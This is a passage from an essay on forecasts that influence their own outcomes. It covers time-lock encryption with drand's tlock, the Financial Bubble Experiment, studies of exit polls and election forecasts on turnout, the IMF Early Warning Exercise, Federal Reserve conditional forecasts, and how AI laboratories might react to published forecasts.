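A network of agents can time a forecast's opening more precisely than a puzzle can. Rivest and colleagues proposed agents who would each publish a new secret at regular intervals, which anyone could use as a key. The agents would not store anyone's messages. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) turned a similar idea into working software using an existing network.

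The network belongs to the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations that produces public random numbers for uses such as lotteries. Its members run software called drand on computers known as nodes. Each node holds a share of a secret number that has never existed in full on any one machine. At fixed intervals, called rounds, the nodes jointly sign the current round's number, and the signature is the public random value. The method has five steps.

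1. The author chooses an opening time and works out the number of that round. The League's quicknet network completes a round every three seconds, so a date one year away is about 10.5 million rounds ahead.
2. The author's computer encrypts the forecast with a random key, then encrypts this key using the round number and the network's public key.
3. The author publishes the encrypted file. The League does not receive it and need not know that it exists.
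4. When the round arrives, the nodes sign its number with their shares. In 2023, signatures from any 13 of the 23 nodes were enough to make the full signature.
5. The network publishes the full signature, as it does in every round. Anyone with the file can now use it to recover the key and read the forecast.

The mathematics uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but no ordinary computer can feasibly work backwards from the result to the number. The network's secret is a number s, and its public key is P = sG, where G is a fixed point that everyone knows. A public procedure turns the round number into another point, H, and the network's signature for that round is sH. The author picks a random number r and publishes rG with the file. A pairing is a function e for which e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)^(xy), so

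e(P, H)^r = e(G, H)^(rs) = e(rG, sH).

The author can calculate the left side immediately, because it needs only r and public information. A reader who does not know r must calculate the right side, which requires the signature sH. Both get the same value, which unlocks the key.

A forecaster cannot stop a published time-locked file from opening at the set time. If a forecaster locks a separate file for every possible pattern of answers, the wrong forecasts will therefore open along with the right one, though readers still need a public list to find them all. Readers also cannot check before the opening time whether a file contains a forecast or gibberish.

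### What tlock depends on

tlock requires that no threshold of nodes colludes. Nodes that pooled enough shares could calculate the signatures for all future rounds and read every locked forecast, and they could do so in private. drand's *Timelock Encryption* says that quicknet started with 22 nodes run by 18 organizations. Since some organizations ran more than one node, the number that would have to conspire may be smaller than the threshold suggests. When membership changes, the nodes replace their shares without changing the secret, so existing files still open on time. Departing members must delete their old shares, because enough of those would still reveal the secret.

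The network must also keep running until the opening date. It has 23 nodes and needs 13 to produce a signature, so losing 11 would stop the signatures. If the League closed down, its members would delete their keys, and files locked to later rounds would stay shut until quantum computers could break them. Retiring a single network can also cause problems. The League has already retired fastnet, and drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* gave users a deadline for moving to quicknet. An author can move a forecast to another network by encrypting it again, but only if someone has kept a readable copy.

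Finally, tlock is not safe against a large quantum computer. drand's *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme* (2023) describes such a machine as unlikely within five to ten years and puts the minimum period of security users should expect at five years, which ends in 2028. Anyone can save a locked file today and open it once such a computer exists, so tlock suits a forecast about next year much better than one about 2040. The assessment also reports a review of the software by Kudelski Security, which found one serious problem and eight lesser ones. The developers fixed them all, and none would have exposed existing files. Kudelski is a founding member of the League, so it was not a fully independent reviewer.

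The network was still running in early December 2026, when the prize-draw website *Random winners anyone can check* was using drand rounds numbered above 34 million. Randamu (2025), a company formed by drand's former team at Protocol Labs, maintains the software. In July 2025 it announced that the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya had joined the League. Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists maintenance work up to the last quarter of 2026 under a funding programme of Filecoin, a data-storage network that relies on the League's random numbers. The League would need support for much longer to open a forecast locked until 2035.

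### Locks open on dates, but questions resolve on events

A time lock can open before the forecast's outcome is known. If an economist forecasts whether US unemployment will pass 10% by June 2028 and sets the lock to open on 30 June, the answer may still be unknown when the forecast becomes public, because the official June figure will not come out until July. A few days will rarely matter, but some questions are settled years late. If a forecaster predicts which company will win a lawsuit and sets the lock to open at the expected end of the trial, an appeal could leave the forecast public while the judges are still deciding. The author cannot extend the lock, because anyone who saved the original file can still open it on the original date.

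The event can also happen well before the lock opens. If unemployment passes 10% in March 2027, the question resolves at once, but the file stays shut for another 15 months. This delay does not contaminate the record, but it keeps readers from learning how good the forecaster was when they may most want to know. The author can shorten it by publishing a hash alongside the locked file and revealing the text as soon as the question resolves. The lock can then be set for well after the last possible resolution date, in case the author never reveals the text. No lock date is safe for a question with no deadline, such as which country will first land people on Mars.

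A lock that opened when the forecast event happened would need someone to report the event. Gwern, in *Time-lock encryption*, remarks that it is hard to imagine how abstract mathematics could be used to detect an assassination and decrypt files in response. Gailly and colleagues suggest that a threshold network could sign a description of a condition instead of the number of a round, and release the signature only once the condition holds. This would be straightforward if the condition were a price recorded on a blockchain, but for a lawsuit or a war the nodes would have to agree on what had happened. A forecasting platform already makes such judgements when it resolves questions, so it could release the key then. But if it alone held the key, it could read the forecasts early, as George can.

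## How much influence does hiding a forecast remove?

Sealing a forecast removes the influence that publishing it would have had. That influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same event both with and without the forecast. Researchers have to compare cases in which people knew the forecast with similar cases in which they didn't. The main experiment with sealed forecasts of financial markets made no such comparison, but several studies of elections have.

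### The Financial Bubble Experiment

In November 2009, Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began a public test of whether it could recognize financial bubbles and predict when they would end. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) argue that tests on past data prove little, because researchers keep adjusting their methods. Forecasts made in advance avoid that problem, but the group did not want to publish them immediately, citing "potential issues of liability, ethics and speculation". It also thought that a full set of forecasts would reveal more about its methods than single forecasts released every month or so.

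Of the reasons for hiding a forecast, preventing speculation is the most closely related to keeping the forecast from affecting its own outcome. If a well-known group announced that a gold bubble would end by February, investors might sell in January, and the price would then fall partly because of the forecast.

The group scanned thousands of price series each week for a pattern in which a price P grows faster than exponentially while oscillating more and more quickly:

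ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ).

Here t is time and t_c is the most likely end of the bubble. The B term describes the accelerating growth, and the C term adds the oscillations. The group fitted this formula to many stretches of each series and to artificial series with similar statistics, then used the spread of the resulting t_c values as its forecast. Each forecast gave a window with a 90% chance of containing the end of the bubble and a narrower one with a 60% chance.

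The group wrote each forecast in a PDF file and posted only the file's hash on arXiv, a public archive of research papers that dates every version. Each new version repeated the earlier hashes, so the group could not quietly drop a forecast. It began with MD5 on 2 November and added SHA-2 hashes four days later because of doubts about MD5's security. It promised to reveal every forecast, successful or not, on a date set in advance. It also said that it was not running a similar experiment elsewhere, but readers could not check this.

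On 3 May 2010, the group revealed its first four forecasts.

| Asset | 90% window for the end of the bubble | Result reported by the group |
|---|---|---|
| IBOVESPA, a Brazilian share index | 19 October to 17 December 2009 | Growth stalled within the window, and an 11% fall came about two weeks after it closed |
| Merrill Lynch index of euro corporate bonds | 11 October 2009 to 9 February 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year, but one to two months before the forecast |
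| Gold | 13 October 2009 to 7 September 2010 | The price began a 13% fall within the window |
| Cotton futures | 5 December 2009 to 9 April 2010 | The price fell 12% within the window, then recovered, and the bubble seemed to continue |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes. They concluded that the bond bubble had been real but had ended before their forecast, and they called cotton a partial success or failure. ETH Zurich's press release, also titled *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), reported a clear change of regime in all four assets, although the paper had found none in cotton.

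Such disagreement was possible because the group had not defined success precisely beforehand. It admitted in its first paper that a precise definition would have been desirable, but left the matter for later. The hashes stopped the group from changing its forecasts, but it could still choose how to judge them. It settled on the largest fall in price, the share of days on which the price rose, and the local growth rate. It then developed a "bubble index", which it said would have led it to reject the bond forecast. Cotton had fallen by similar amounts at other times in the previous year, so an unskilled forecaster might also have caught such a fall.

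The second round covered seven assets and gave end dates for four. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) say in the second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* that they made these forecasts using data up to about 12 May, but the first arXiv version is dated 31 May, after all four 90% windows had opened. The arXiv date therefore does not rule out that they used prices from the intervening weeks, though there is no sign that they did.

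The third round was the largest. In the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) committed to 27 assets in November 2010 and revealed them in May 2011. They scored each forecast 1 (best), 0 or −1 (worst), and called the scores "somewhat subjective". On whether a bubble had existed, 24 assets scored 1 and three scored 0. The group also forecast end dates for 25 of the assets. Excluding copper and sugar, 15 of those forecasts scored 1, five scored 0 and three scored −1.

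The 27 tests behind these scores were not independent, and one fall across many markets could have produced most of the successes. At least 21 of the assets had a major price correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data the group used, and 23 of the 25 windows for end dates had opened by that day. The scores also lack a comparison with how often a forecaster who picked assets and dates at random would have done as well.

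The group sealed every forecast, so even a perfect record would not have shown how much influence sealing removed. To measure that, the group would have had to publish some forecasts immediately and compare how those assets and the others performed. The influence might have been slight, since a university group's opinion about gold competes with those of thousands of traders, or it might have been large enough to turn a wrong forecast into a right one. The experiment did show that a research group could keep forecasts sealed for six months and then reveal the failures along with the successes.

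### Voting after the result is known

Many countries have laws that hide one kind of forecast, the exit poll. A 2003 survey of 66 countries, cited in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015), found that 41 of the 59 that allowed exit polls banned their publication until all voting had ended. France has such a ban, and a change in its voting calendar let the researchers compare elections in which voters in the same places knew the likely result with elections in which they didn't.

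In French presidential elections, television channels publish estimates of the result at 8 p.m. on Sunday, when the last polling stations on the mainland close. The estimates combine exit polls with early counts and are typically within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final share. Until 2005, the territories west of the mainland were still voting when the estimates came out, at about 9 a.m. local time in French Polynesia and 2 p.m. in the American territories, so most people there probably knew who had won before they voted. The government then moved voting in these territories to Saturday, starting with the 2007 presidential election.

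Turnout rose across France in 2007. To allow for this general rise, the researchers compared the change in turnout in the western territories after the reform with the change in the eastern territories, which had always voted before the estimates came out. This method is called difference-in-differences.

| Territories | Turnout in 2002 | Turnout in 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western (knew the estimates in 2002 but not in 2007) | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
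| Eastern (did not know them in either year) | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

Turnout rose by about 10 points more in the west than in the east (11 before rounding). Morton and colleagues attribute the difference to the estimates, which had presumably persuaded some people that their vote no longer mattered.

The 11-point estimate has a standard error of 4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19. Giving more weight to territories with more voters raised the standard error to 5 or 6 points. When the researchers used all presidential elections from 1981 to 2012 and added mainland departments as further comparisons, their estimates ranged from 6 to 18 points, depending on how they allowed for long-term trends in turnout.

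The method also assumes that turnout would have changed equally in the west and the east without the reform. The researchers checked this with parliamentary elections, in which each territory chooses its own representatives, so the result on the mainland does not settle the local contest. They found no significant effect, as expected. But the simplest version of this check gave an estimate of 4 points with a standard error of 5, so something else could still have raised turnout in the west by several points.

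The evidence on vote choice is much weaker. Before the reform, each extra point in the leading candidate's margin on the mainland was associated with about 1.2 extra points in the west, and afterwards with about 4 fewer. Morton and colleagues take this as evidence of a bandwagon effect that disappeared once western voters no longer knew who was ahead. However, the later figure comes from only four rounds of voting, two in 2007 and two in 2012, and western voters may have had different opinions of those candidates. Even if the effect was real, the data cannot show whether people switched to the winner or the loser's supporters stayed at home.

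The estimates seem to have changed many people's behaviour, but this barely affected the estimates' accuracy. The western territories had about 1.5% of French voters. If 11% of them stayed at home, that was less than 0.2% of the national electorate, and even if they would all have voted the same way, each candidate's share would have changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. The effect would matter much more for a forecast of turnout in Martinique than for one of the national result. A forecast can influence people strongly without distorting its score much if those people have little effect on the outcome being forecast.

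### The leak of 2017

French law does not bind Belgian and Swiss media, which regularly publish leaked polls while France is still voting. On 7 May 2017, the day of the run-off between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, Belgian outlets published surveys of people who had voted or intended to. Fortune (2017) attributes the surveys to four unnamed pollsters. According to InterAksyon (2017), the Belgian broadcaster RTBF put Macron at 62% to 64%. He won with 66.1% of the vote.

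*Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections* (Grillo and Raiber, 2024) compares turnout at different times of that day with the same pattern in the first round of 2017 and in the elections of 2012 and 2022, because fewer people might vote in the last hours of any election. The comparison with 2022 suggests that the leak lowered turnout by 1.1 percentage points. The fall was larger in departments near the Belgian border, which makes it more likely that the leak was the cause.

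The 2022 working paper of the same title gave a much larger fall of 3 to 4 points, with the caveat that turnout had followed similar trends in earlier elections. The estimate evidently depends heavily on the choice of comparison. But 1.1 points may be too low, because there was also a leak in the comparison year. Marine Strauss reported for Reuters in 2022 that RTBF and the newspaper La Libre had published exit polls three hours before voting ended in the big cities, putting Macron at 55% to 58%. If that leak also kept people at home, comparing the two years understates the effect.

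Even the higher estimate is well below 11 points. One plausible reason is that many people had already voted by the time of the leak, and others did not see it. Another is that those who did see it had only an unofficial figure, while voters in the overseas territories had almost the final result. Hiding a forecast removes more influence if people would otherwise have seen it early and believed it.

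Grillo and Raiber also found some evidence of a small underdog effect, which may have reduced Macron's winning margin by up to 1 point. Whether this would change a forecast's score depends on the question. With a lead of 32 points, Macron would have won with or without the leak, so a forecast of the winner would have scored the same. But a 1-point change in the margin changes each candidate's share by half a point. If the question had been whether Macron would get more than 66.5% of the vote, the leak could have changed the answer from yes to no.

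A published poll can also raise turnout. In *Identifying the effect of election closeness on voter turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2024) studied national referendums in Switzerland using daily records of postal votes in Geneva. Turnout rose sharply immediately after the release of polls that showed a closer race. It had not been higher or rising faster before the release, which suggests that the polls caused the increase. The effects were largest where newspapers reported most on close polls. Hiding a poll may therefore raise turnout if the poll shows one side far ahead and lower it if the poll shows a close race. Because these effects are opposite, their average over many polls could be near zero even if almost every poll had an effect.

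### Probability forecasts and voters

By the time exit polls are published, most people have already voted. Forecasts made weeks before an election leave people more time to react, and many now give each candidate's probability of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether presenting a forecast as a probability makes people less likely to vote.

A small lead in votes can mean a high probability of winning. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get a share m of the vote in a two-way race, with a typical error s, the probability of winning is

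P(win) = Φ((m − 0.5)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an expected share of 55% and a typical error of 4.4 points, the probability of winning is about 87%. A reader who confuses the two numbers may expect a landslide.

In the first experiment, 4,151 members of a US survey panel read about an invented Senate race. The researchers showed some of them the expected vote share of the candidate whose views they shared, some the candidate's probability of winning, and some both. People who saw a vote share of 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while people who saw a probability of 87% expected 64.6%. Those who saw probabilities were also more certain about who would win. About 93% of participants in every group said they would vote, so the forecasts had no clear effect on intentions to vote.

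In the second experiment, 1,171 people played a five-round game on assigned teams. Each player started with $15 and could pay $1 in each round to vote, which they were told would improve their team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly generated vote share and a randomly generated probability of winning.

Because the forecasts were random, the researchers could measure their effect directly. Players voted less often as the stated probability moved away from 50%. A probability 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The stated vote share had no detectable effect.

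Westwood and colleagues suggested that an effect of this size could have mattered in the 2016 presidential election. Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than 1 point each. But lower turnout changes the result only if it reduces one side's vote more than the other's. In the game, the researchers found no evidence that players on the leading team reacted differently from players on the trailing team. Their case for an effect on the result therefore depends on evidence that Democrats were more likely to see the forecasts, which appeared on websites with mostly left-leaning audiences.

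The study drew strong criticism. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, objected that it had shown people to be underconfident, since participants who saw a probability of 87% put the candidate's chance of winning at only 69.9% on average. But the researchers had claimed only that probabilities make people more confident than vote shares do, and participants who saw the matching vote share of 55% put the chance lower, at 59.6%. Also, 38% of participants gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning, so many of the low answers may reflect confusion between the two rather than doubt about the forecast.

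The two formats were also not fully equivalent. Half the people who saw only a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. If that margin had covered every source of error, a candidate expected to get 55% would have been almost certain to win, with a probability far above 87%. Participants seem to have ignored the margin, since showing it made no difference to their answers. Even so, we cannot tell from the experiment exactly how far either format misled people.

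Oleg Urminsky agreed that probabilities lead to more extreme beliefs but doubted that they keep people from voting. In four similar studies with 854 people, he and Lucy Shen had found no significant effect on voting intentions, and the format made the least difference to beliefs in close races, where a few missing votes matter most. Messing replied that surveys can hardly detect an effect when almost everybody says they will vote, because saying so takes no effort. That objection is fair, and 854 people are too few to rule out an effect of a few percentage points.

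The game's prices are a more serious problem. Voting cost $1, and a vote that decided the round was worth $4 to the player, the difference between gaining and losing $2. Voting therefore made financial sense only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the round. In most rounds, players would have done better to keep their dollar, so a lopsided forecast may have helped them decide sensibly. People vote in real elections partly out of duty or concern for the country, and a forecast may weaken those motives less than it weakens a financial one. The game shows that probabilities can influence a costly choice, but its figures don't estimate how much turnout was lost in 2016.

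Forecasts can also influence people other than voters. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Some traders may have misread the same counts independently. If the model did move the odds, its error spread to a second forecast, and anyone comparing the two could have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

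### How far the election evidence applies to AI

Studies of elections can measure a forecast's influence because there are many voters and each has little power. Individual reactions largely average out, leaving an effect that researchers can compare between places. The development of advanced AI depends on a few laboratories and governments, so one reader's reaction could determine the outcome being forecast, and there may be no similar case to compare it with.

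The 2016 election gives examples of such readers. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. They also note that the FBI director, James Comey, was certain she would win when he told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into her emails. Published forecasts were only one possible source of that confidence. If they did affect Comey's decision, they may have had more influence through him than through the turnout of thousands of voters, although a difference-in-differences study can't measure the effect of a single letter.

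The direction of the effect on French turnout does not carry over to laboratories or governments either. Voters who learn that the result is settled may stay at home because their own vote no longer matters. A laboratory cannot reason this way, because its decisions can change the outcome. If it reads that a competitor will probably release a much stronger model within six months, it may hurry to release its own or switch to a different line of work. A government that reads the same forecast may speed up a new law or increase its funding for domestic laboratories.

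Laboratories also know their own results and plans better than an outside forecaster does, whereas people in Martinique had no other way to learn what the television estimates showed. A public forecast may therefore change little inside the laboratory it describes and much more among investors, competitors and politicians. AI systems that forecast from a laboratory's internal data would be an exception, since they could give its managers new information.

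A laboratory can react to one forecast, then read the next and react again, so small effects may add up in a way they hardly can with a single election day. If a forecaster published an update every three months and each one led a laboratory to bring a release forward by a week, two years of updates would bring it forward by eight weeks. A study of any single update might miss a one-week change.

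When a forecaster seals forecasts repeatedly, readers can also guess some of those still sealed from what it has already published. On 3 May 2010, the Financial Bubble Experiment publicly reported that cotton was still in a bubble. Its second round of sealed forecasts, later that month, included a bubble in cotton, which readers of the report could have guessed without breaking a hash. Similarly, when an AI forecast about 2027 opens, readers could use what they learn about the forecaster's reasoning to guess what it has sealed about 2028.

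Hiding one forecast also does little if others publish similar ones. According to Westwood and colleagues, more than 9,800 news articles referred to probability forecasts in the three months before the 2016 election, so sealing one forecast of a Clinton victory would hardly have changed what voters believed. Sealing would have removed the forecaster's own influence on the result, but the forecaster's score would still have reflected any influence the other forecasts had.

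The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the wording of the question matters. In 2017, a shift of half a point could not have changed the winner but could have decided whether Macron passed 66.5%. Many questions about AI have similar thresholds, such as whether a laboratory will release a model that scores above 90% on a certain test by 30 June. If the model is ready in late June, the laboratory can decide the answer by moving the release by a week. A forecast that prompts such a change can raise its own Brier score from 0.04 to 0.64, even if it barely affects long-term AI progress.

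## When does restricting the audience protect the record?

Restricting a forecast to a few named readers only prevents the people left out from reacting to it. Forecasters usually pick an audience that can act on the forecast, so the people who see it are often those most able to change the outcome.

The linear drift model from the first section, in which a forecast pulls an event's probability part of the way towards itself, can show how much influence remains. Suppose a bill to regulate AI has a 30% chance of passing this year, and a forecaster puts it at 60%. A minister who hears this may decide that the bill deserves more effort, and companies that hear it may stop lobbying and prepare to comply. Let the total influence be a = 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the minister and 0.1 from the public. Full publication moves the probability to 45%. Showing the forecast only to the minister moves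 it to

30% + 0.4 × (60% − 30%) = 42%.

| Who sees the 60% forecast before resolution | Influence | Probability that the bill passes | Expected Brier score of the 60% forecaster | Expected Brier score of a rival who privately says 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| The minister only | 0.4 | 42% | 0.276 | 0.258 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 45% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Restriction removes only 3 of the 15 percentage points, and it cleans the scores in the same proportion. If p is the original probability and f the forecast, influence changes the forecaster's expected Brier score by

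a(f − p)(1 − 2f).

Contamination is therefore proportional to a, so excluding people who account for a fifth of the influence removes a fifth of the contamination. The forecaster who said 60% still gains 0.024, down from 0.03.

Restricting a forecast's audience works much better when the excluded people have most of the influence over the outcome. The pollsters and journalists who see exit polls before voting ends cast very few of the votes, so hiding the polls from everyone else removes nearly all of the polls' influence on the result. An auditor who only dates and scores forecasts has no influence on the outcome.

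The example also assumes that both groups push the outcome in the same direction. A warning about a financial crisis may lead ministers to prevent it and investors to cause it. If the ministers' influence is −0.2 and the investors' is +0.2, publishing a 60% forecast leaves the probability of a crisis at 30%, while showing it only to ministers lowers the probability to 24%. In this case, restricting the audience increases contamination, though a government would accept a worse forecasting score to reduce the risk of a crisis.

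### The Early Warning Exercise

The Early Warning Exercise is a long-running example from international finance of a warning for ministers only. In late 2008, finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to develop it. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) describes the exercise as covering tail risks, which are unlikely but could do great damage. The two institutions present their findings in private twice a year.

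GlobalCapital reported a debate about this secrecy at the IMF's 2009 meetings in Istanbul. Jean-Pierre Landau, deputy governor of the French central bank, warned that publishing the findings might trigger the scenario that worried the authorities. Jonathan Ostry, who led the exercise at the IMF, agreed that this was a real concern. The IMF later gave different reasons for confidentiality: it wanted ministers to speak frankly, and it did not want anyone to confuse the tail risks with its main forecast. None of these reasons was about protecting a track record.

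The audience is small and powerful. Zettelmeyer (2018), in *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance*, reports that each of the IMF's 24 constituencies (countries or groups of countries) may send two people, and that the presenters hand out nothing in writing. Robinson (2014), in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, puts total attendance at about 80, including staff and guests, and notes that nobody takes formal minutes. The restriction keeps out the traders and depositors whose panic Landau feared, but the finance ministers and central bank governors who attend can change budgets, interest rates and bank rules.

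There is little sign that they do so because of the exercise. Robinson interviewed officials from member countries, and very few could name a policy the exercise had influenced. One central bank governor had asked staff to follow up on a risk, and one finance minister had used an idea in a speech. IMF staff thought some participants had changed their minds about particular risks. In a later survey by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, more than 90% of respondents from Executive Directors' offices who expressed a view said their authorities found the presentation useful. Yet most senior officials did not know what it had covered, even in countries that had sent someone.

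The exercise's influence may therefore be small, but the secrecy makes it hard to tell. If a governor tightened bank rules after a presentation, no minutes would link the two, and the governor would have reason not to mention it. Researchers could at least estimate how French election estimates affected turnout, because they knew who had seen them and when.

### Judging warnings from outside the room

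Outsiders cannot calculate a score for the exercise. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), it looks for weaknesses that could lead to a crisis and does not try to predict crises. *Coordination Critical to Ensuring the Early Warning Exercise Is Effective* (Brooks, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) describes IMF presentations that rated countries green, amber or red. Even people who attended could not calculate a Brier score for a red rating with no probability and no deadline.

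Zettelmeyer had access to the internal storyboards of the IMF's presentations from 2013 to 2017 and judged their quality to be high. In October 2013 the IMF warned about a possible slowdown in China, six months before it began to do so in its main public report. In April 2015 it warned of the risk of rising protectionism in the United States. These examples are impressive, but readers without the storyboards cannot count the other warnings that did not come true.

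The best-known case is the "taper tantrum" of 2013. In April that year, the IMF suggested in its published *World Economic Outlook* that if the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates early, any rise in the risk premium on emerging-market debt would probably be limited and temporary. In the confidential presentation, the IMF told ministers to prepare for volatility and recommended specific measures. On 22 May, testimony by the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, unsettled markets, and emerging-market yields rose much more than standard models had predicted. Robinson concludes that the IMF gave its clearest warning to its smallest audience. Anyone who judged the IMF only by its publications would have underrated its foresight.

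Even this success is not clear-cut. Zettelmeyer says the presentation treated the danger as a medium-term risk, but the trouble came within weeks. In an earlier evaluation by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, national authorities complained that the IMF's warnings about tapering had been neither timely nor clear. Outsiders cannot settle who is right without a dated text.

Warnings that do not come true are even harder to judge, because they may have worked. Zettelmeyer proposes a partial test for the *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's public counterpart to the exercise. The report usually warns of a weakness, such as heavy corporate debt, and a shock that could expose it. If the shock arrives without the predicted damage, the IMF probably exaggerated the weakness.

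Emerging markets provided such a test in 2015 and 2016, when commodity prices collapsed and capital inflows stopped about as suddenly as in 2008. The IMF's analysis suggested severe damage in countries whose companies had borrowed heavily. Several countries had recessions, but there was no crisis on the scale of earlier ones. The IMF may have overstated the danger, or governments may have built up their defences, possibly on its advice. The test works only if the warning did not lead ministers to reduce the weakness, but the IMF wants them to reduce it.

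Brooks and colleagues want a short public summary of the findings. Robinson also wants more openness, arguing that people outside the IMF are already discussing many of the topics. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* gave "qualified support" to wider outreach. According to *The Chairman's Summing Up*, the IMF's directors disagreed about sharing the findings but agreed that any change must not compromise candour or access to confidential information. Publishing the full presentations after several years would let outsiders check them with much less danger to markets, though ministers might still speak less freely. The Federal Reserve similarly publishes its own forecasts after a delay.

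### Federal Reserve staff forecasts

Before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, the Federal Reserve's staff forecast growth and inflation. Researchers still call the document the Greenbook, though the Tealbook replaced it in 2010. Policymakers read it before they vote, and the public can read it about five years later. Anyone can then compare every forecast with what happened, so the staff cannot hide their failures. The delay keeps investors from reacting to the document in time to affect most of its forecasts.

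Restricting a forecast to policymakers does not stop them from changing the outcome in response to it. Suppose a central bank's staff forecast 4% inflation for next year, assuming interest rates stay at 5%. The committee raises rates to 6%, partly because of the forecast, and inflation turns out to be 3.4%. Comparing the forecast with the outcome gives an error of 0.6 percentage points, even though the staff may have been right about what would have happened if rates had stayed at 5%.

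The staff state the interest rate path that each forecast assumes. This path is often close to no change and need not be the one they expect. In *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, Faust and Wright (2008) developed a way to test such forecasts, which they set out in detail in a 2006 working paper of the same title.

They start with two forecasts. The conditional forecast, which the staff write down, takes the assumed interest rates as given. The unconditional forecast, which the staff may never write down, is what they really expect to happen. Faust and Wright assume that the gap between them depends only on how far the assumed rates differ from the rates the staff expect:

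conditional forecast − unconditional forecast = Σ β × (assumed rate − expected rate).

The sum covers each quarter up to the forecast date, and β measures how strongly the staff believe interest rates in that quarter affect inflation. In the example, suppose the staff privately expected rates of 6% and believed that each extra point would lower inflation by 0.5 points. With only one period, the right-hand side is −0.5 × (5 − 6) = 0.5, so their unconditional forecast was 3.5%, only 0.1 points from the outcome.

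A researcher does not know β, but can estimate it from many forecasts with the equation

conditional forecast − outcome = Σ β × (assumed rate − expected rate) + γ × (information known at the time) + chance.

If the staff used their information well, γ should be zero. For example, if their inflation forecasts are too high whenever they forecast high inflation, even after allowing for interest rates, the staff could have noticed the pattern and corrected it. Economists call forecasts without such patterns efficient. An efficient forecast can still have large errors, as long as nobody could have predicted them from what the staff knew.

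The record also lacks the expected interest rates, so Faust and Wright tried two substitutes. The first was futures prices, which reflect what traders expected. This assumes that traders and the central bank expected the same rates, and futures proved unreliable beyond one or two quarters. The second was the rates that actually followed. Because later news can move both interest rates and inflation, the researchers used only the part of the rate gap that they could predict from information available when the staff made the forecast.

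They applied both versions to 85 Greenbook forecasts from 1988 to 1999 and 22 forecasts that the Bank of England published between 1998 and 2003. Using futures prices, they found inefficiency in both banks' forecasts. Using actual rates, they found it in the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts for the current and next quarter, with weak signs of it in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. They found none in the Bank of England's forecasts, probably because the sample was too small to reveal it. In several cases, allowing for the assumed rates strengthened the evidence that the staff's forecasts were inefficient, because it removed noise that had partly hidden the pattern in their errors.

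The method is useful here because a researcher can adjust for the difference between actual interest rates and the assumed path without knowing whether the staff's forecast caused the committee's decision. But the adjustment covers only interest rates. If the forecast also led the chairman to give a speech that calmed investors, the effect of that speech could remain in the score. The method also needs dozens of similar forecasts, which a forecaster of rare events, such as the passage of a particular AI law, will not have.

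Faust and Wright concluded that conditional forecasts are a "substantial impediment" to judging a central bank, because poor forecasting can go unnoticed for longer. Faust and Leeper, in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, argue that central banks should prioritize publishing unconditional forecasts, which outsiders can hardly work out from conditional ones. Unconditional forecasts are easier to score but are again exposed to contamination, because a forecast of 3.5% includes the staff's guess about what the committee will do, and the committee may change its plans after reading it.

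### Earthquake predictions

Researchers who predict earthquakes also restrict their audience, although a prediction cannot cause or prevent an earthquake. *Predictability of Great Earthquakes* (Kossobokov, 2015) describes a test of the M8 algorithm, which looks for warning signs in patterns of smaller earthquakes. Since 1992 the test has covered 262 fixed circles around the world, each 667 km in radius, for earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, and 180 smaller circles for magnitude 7.5 or more. Each January and July, about 150 observers receive the alarms for the next six months.

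In the drift model, a is zero no matter who reads the alarms, so publishing them would not change the score and the restriction must serve another purpose. *Experiment in Prospective Earthquake Prediction Using Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP) Algorithm* (Shebalin, 2007) explains why access was restricted in a related test. A public prediction could cause anxiety and profiteering, so only a disaster management authority should release one. The researchers gave access to professionals who accepted this rule, and opened each prediction to everyone once the earthquake struck or the alarm expired, whether it had been right or wrong.

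Restricting the audience would have mattered if the researchers had instead forecast how many people the same earthquake would kill. An official who read that forecast could have made it wrong by evacuating a town.

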